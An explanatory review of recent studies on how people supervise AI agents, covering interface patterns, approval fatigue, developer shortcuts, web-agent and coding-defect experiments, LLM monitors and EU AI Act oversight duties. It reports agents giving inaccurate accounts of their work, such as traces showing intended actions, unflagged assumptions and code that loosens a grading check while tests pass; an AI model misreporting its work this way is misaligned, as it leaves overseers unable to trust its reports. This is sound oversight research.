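Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent from Microsoft, offers most of the usual ways to supervise an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how users can edit the plan before work starts, watch the agent's browser live, take over the browser and approve actions that cannot be undone. They can also read a log with screenshots and a final summary.

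| Pattern | What the supervisor can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | Correct the approach before work starts | Many choices come up only later, and the agent may depart from the plan |
| Action log | Check what the agent did | Important steps are buried among routine ones |
| Live view | See a mistake as it happens | The supervisor has to be looking at the time |
| Approval request | Refuse a risky action | People stop reading requests that come too often |
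| Summary | Catch up quickly | It omits most actions, and the agent wrote it |
| Stop and takeover | Halt the agent or do a step by hand | Some actions are already under way or irreversible |

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) found further patterns among 22 agent systems. Some agents have a watch mode, which requires the user to supervise them directly on sensitive sites such as a bank's. Others let users edit what the agent has stored about them or set rules for when it must ask. Agents with low-level access to a computer often run in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine. Many interfaces show that the sandbox exists, but few show whether it is still working.

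Approval requests are the hardest of these to get right. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many requests that they stop paying attention to them. Asking less often would help and seems feasible. In the coding sessions, only 0.3 percent of the actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt the user about once every five sessions, but it would miss harmful actions that nobody had thought to list.

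Stopping an agent also gives the supervisor little control over what happens next. Feng and colleagues note that designers must decide whether the agent aborts at once or finishes its current step, and how to undo recent work. Magentic-UI's users wanted to go back to a faulty step, change it and continue from there. When the agent asked for approval, they also wanted to be able to suggest an alternative, not just accept or refuse.

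### How developers supervise in practice

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, wrote standing instructions, drew up plans with it and broke large jobs into small ones.

The people supervising the agent rarely watched it work. When they did, they mostly skimmed, or noticed indirect signs such as an unusually long run. Some found that correcting an agent halfway through was unreliable, and one described having to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

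Most of the discussion was about reviewing finished code. One developer read and approved every line, since colleagues would rely on knowing what the code did. Others found this impractical because there was so much code and they hadn't written it. After each fix, they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

They therefore took shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
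- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and spot-checked files.
- They trusted the agent when it used a programming language or library they didn't know.

One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Their agreement helps only if the agents do not make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is fair, but some shortcuts are safer than others. Relying on the plan is risky when reports drift towards it, and trusting the agent on unfamiliar material means developers skip the check where they are least able to notice a mistake.

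The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company. They also gave agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to do without live monitoring. People who leave an agent running for a day may have to supervise it differently.

### Three studies of a web agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people could find a web agent's mistakes. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

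In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's standard trace while running three tasks at once. They had to order a pizza, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations wrong.

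The mistakes were small but changed the result. In the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price in six attempts, so it estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

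In the faulty pizza order, the trace listed three added items, but the browser showed only two. The participant believed the trace. The trace recorded what the agent had tried to do and not the result, like a display that shows only a valve's demanded position.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many focused on the final answer. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

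The second study compared three shorter designs. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, whether the agent had met each one, and what the agent had assumed. Participants, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged whether a finished task was correct.

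| Design | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

The specification did best but took longest. The comparison is rough because each design had its own three tasks, and some may have been harder than others. Participants' written explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart made the process easy to follow but did not show whether the agent had carried out each step properly.

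For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

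| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to find an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Here *g* is the difference between means, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for small samples. People found errors faster and accuracy hardly changed, but those who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right. All three estimates are uncertain. The interval for speed includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it.

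In the published averages, the small gain in accuracy came from participants accepting all 24 correct answers with the new interface instead of 22. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one produced no more correct rejections, much like the fuller displays that encouraged agreement bias in the vehicle-selection experiments.

The ticks may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers marked requirements by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. Participants could use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday use.

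The agent in the third study used GPT-5, and agents have improved considerably since then. They should make fewer mistakes now, but the automation conundrum suggests that people would not be any better at catching the ones that remain.

### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that tracked people's checks step by step. Each of 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect, meaning that the code still passed the tests. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

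Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most participants had not simply accepted the code. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds, so a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would give a total of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this error. The table shows how far participants got with the silent defects.

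| Step | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop is between doing any check and doing a relevant one, so an interface might help more by showing which requirements the tests have not covered than by urging people to check. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognise it.

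The code was on the screen throughout, so the data was available, but without observability. Experience helped people make sense of the code. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. People also spent longer on tasks in which they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks in which they didn't (5.8 minutes).

A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this finding is tentative.

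Participants fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. By then they had seen their first-round results and had more practice. Success ranged from 8 to 75 percent depending on the task, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often developers miss defects at work. Because the experiment used one interface throughout, it shows where checking fails but not which display would prevent those failures.

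### Finding information faster

Better presentation makes traces easier to use. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) built *AgentGUI*, a dashboard that divides an agent's work into separate views, including an activity feed, a timeline and the files it produced. Eight people answered questions about two finished runs, one with AgentGUI and one with the agent's existing dashboard. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, got 93 percent right instead of 80, and reported less effort and frustration.

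In the quiz, people looked up facts, such as how long the agent had spent on part of its work, and they knew from the questions where to look. A supervisor usually has no such question to start from. The result is good evidence that people can find information faster, but it does not show that they would notice an error.

HANSEL, the system from Zhang and colleagues, is aimed more directly at checking answers. It picks out the web pages that an agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters and search terms. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong city, the user can see the mistake on the page and correct it there. In a study of 14 people, correctly completed checking tasks took less time and effort with HANSEL. The comparison covers only those tasks, so it does not show that people caught more errors.

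The selection of pages can also be incomplete. HANSEL found 86 percent of the pages that human annotators considered necessary.

### Steps or requirements

Most agent interfaces are built around steps, and supervisors need them. In the second Grunde-McLaughlin study, some participants felt lost without the agent's process. Participants returned to the full trace eight times when using the specification and four times when using the flowchart. Those asked which design was best for checking an answer ranked the full trace first, even though it was the least liked.

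But a list of steps is poor at showing what the agent failed to do. On the recipe site, the agent often did not scroll down to the appetiser section. Every step in the trace could look sensible, and nothing marked the missing step. A display built around requirements could list "all tuna appetisers" at the top and show that the agent had not confirmed it.

Assumptions are useful for a similar reason. They show where the agent chose among several paths, a choice the user could not always have specified beforehand. A designer using coactive design would treat assumptions as places where a person can help, so the user should be able to change them.

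The weakness of a requirements display is that somebody has to write it. If the agent does, the list may repeat its misunderstanding, and a neat set of ticks can make a wrong answer look thoroughly checked. The safest version would link each requirement to evidence from outside the agent's own text, such as a web page, a file or a test result. For the aquarium task, it might look like this:

| Item | Evidence | What the user can do |
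|---|---|---|
| Price of an annual pass | Aquarium's price page | Open the page |
| Ticket for the five-year-old | Not found. The agent used an estimate | Enter the price |
| Days of the four visits | Not given. Prices vary by day | Choose the days |
| Washington resident | Not given. The agent assumed "no" | Change to "yes" |

The steps would stay one click away for anyone who wants to see how the agent reached its result. The table has no ticks, because a tick should mean that something other than the agent has checked the item. This version would probably take longer to use than the one in the third study, and nobody has tested whether it would help supervisors catch more errors.

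Another AI system could help draw up such a list. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models acting as monitors could pick out consequential decisions that a user should verify. In one example, code that should have counted only exact matches as correct also accepted answers with a similar meaning. Such a change alters what a score means, but the existing tests can still pass. Organising the evidence into linked groups helped the monitors detect and locate such decisions in most of the settings tested. The main experiments tested the monitors, not their users, so it is still unclear whether the list would help people make better decisions. People could also come to rely on the monitor as they now rely on passing tests.

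### Supervising for months

All of these user experiments were short, but Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they supervised an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each week the tutors read at least five finished conversations and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. This kind of job is likely to become common, although the assistant in this study chatted with students and did not carry out long tasks by itself.

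The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive. They were unsure what they were aiming for or whether their feedback made any difference. One tutor noticed having objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another.

In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions using the tutors' earlier feedback. The filter made the work more interesting and sharing gave the tutors a sense of community, but they still doubted that their feedback mattered.

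This doubt was reasonable, because the project used their feedback to change the assistant only that once, and an interface can't confirm changes that haven't been made. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, so it cannot show whether boredom made them worse at the job.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Supervision of this kind may become a legal duty. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

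The duty depends on what people use the system for, not on whether it is an agent. Faas and colleagues note that it may apply in education when AI helps grade or assess students. An agent that orders pizza would not normally count as high-risk. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

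A stop button and a readable log would help a provider comply, but they do not ensure anyone notices an error. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require. A provider could test this by planting errors in the system's work and counting how many its overseers catch.
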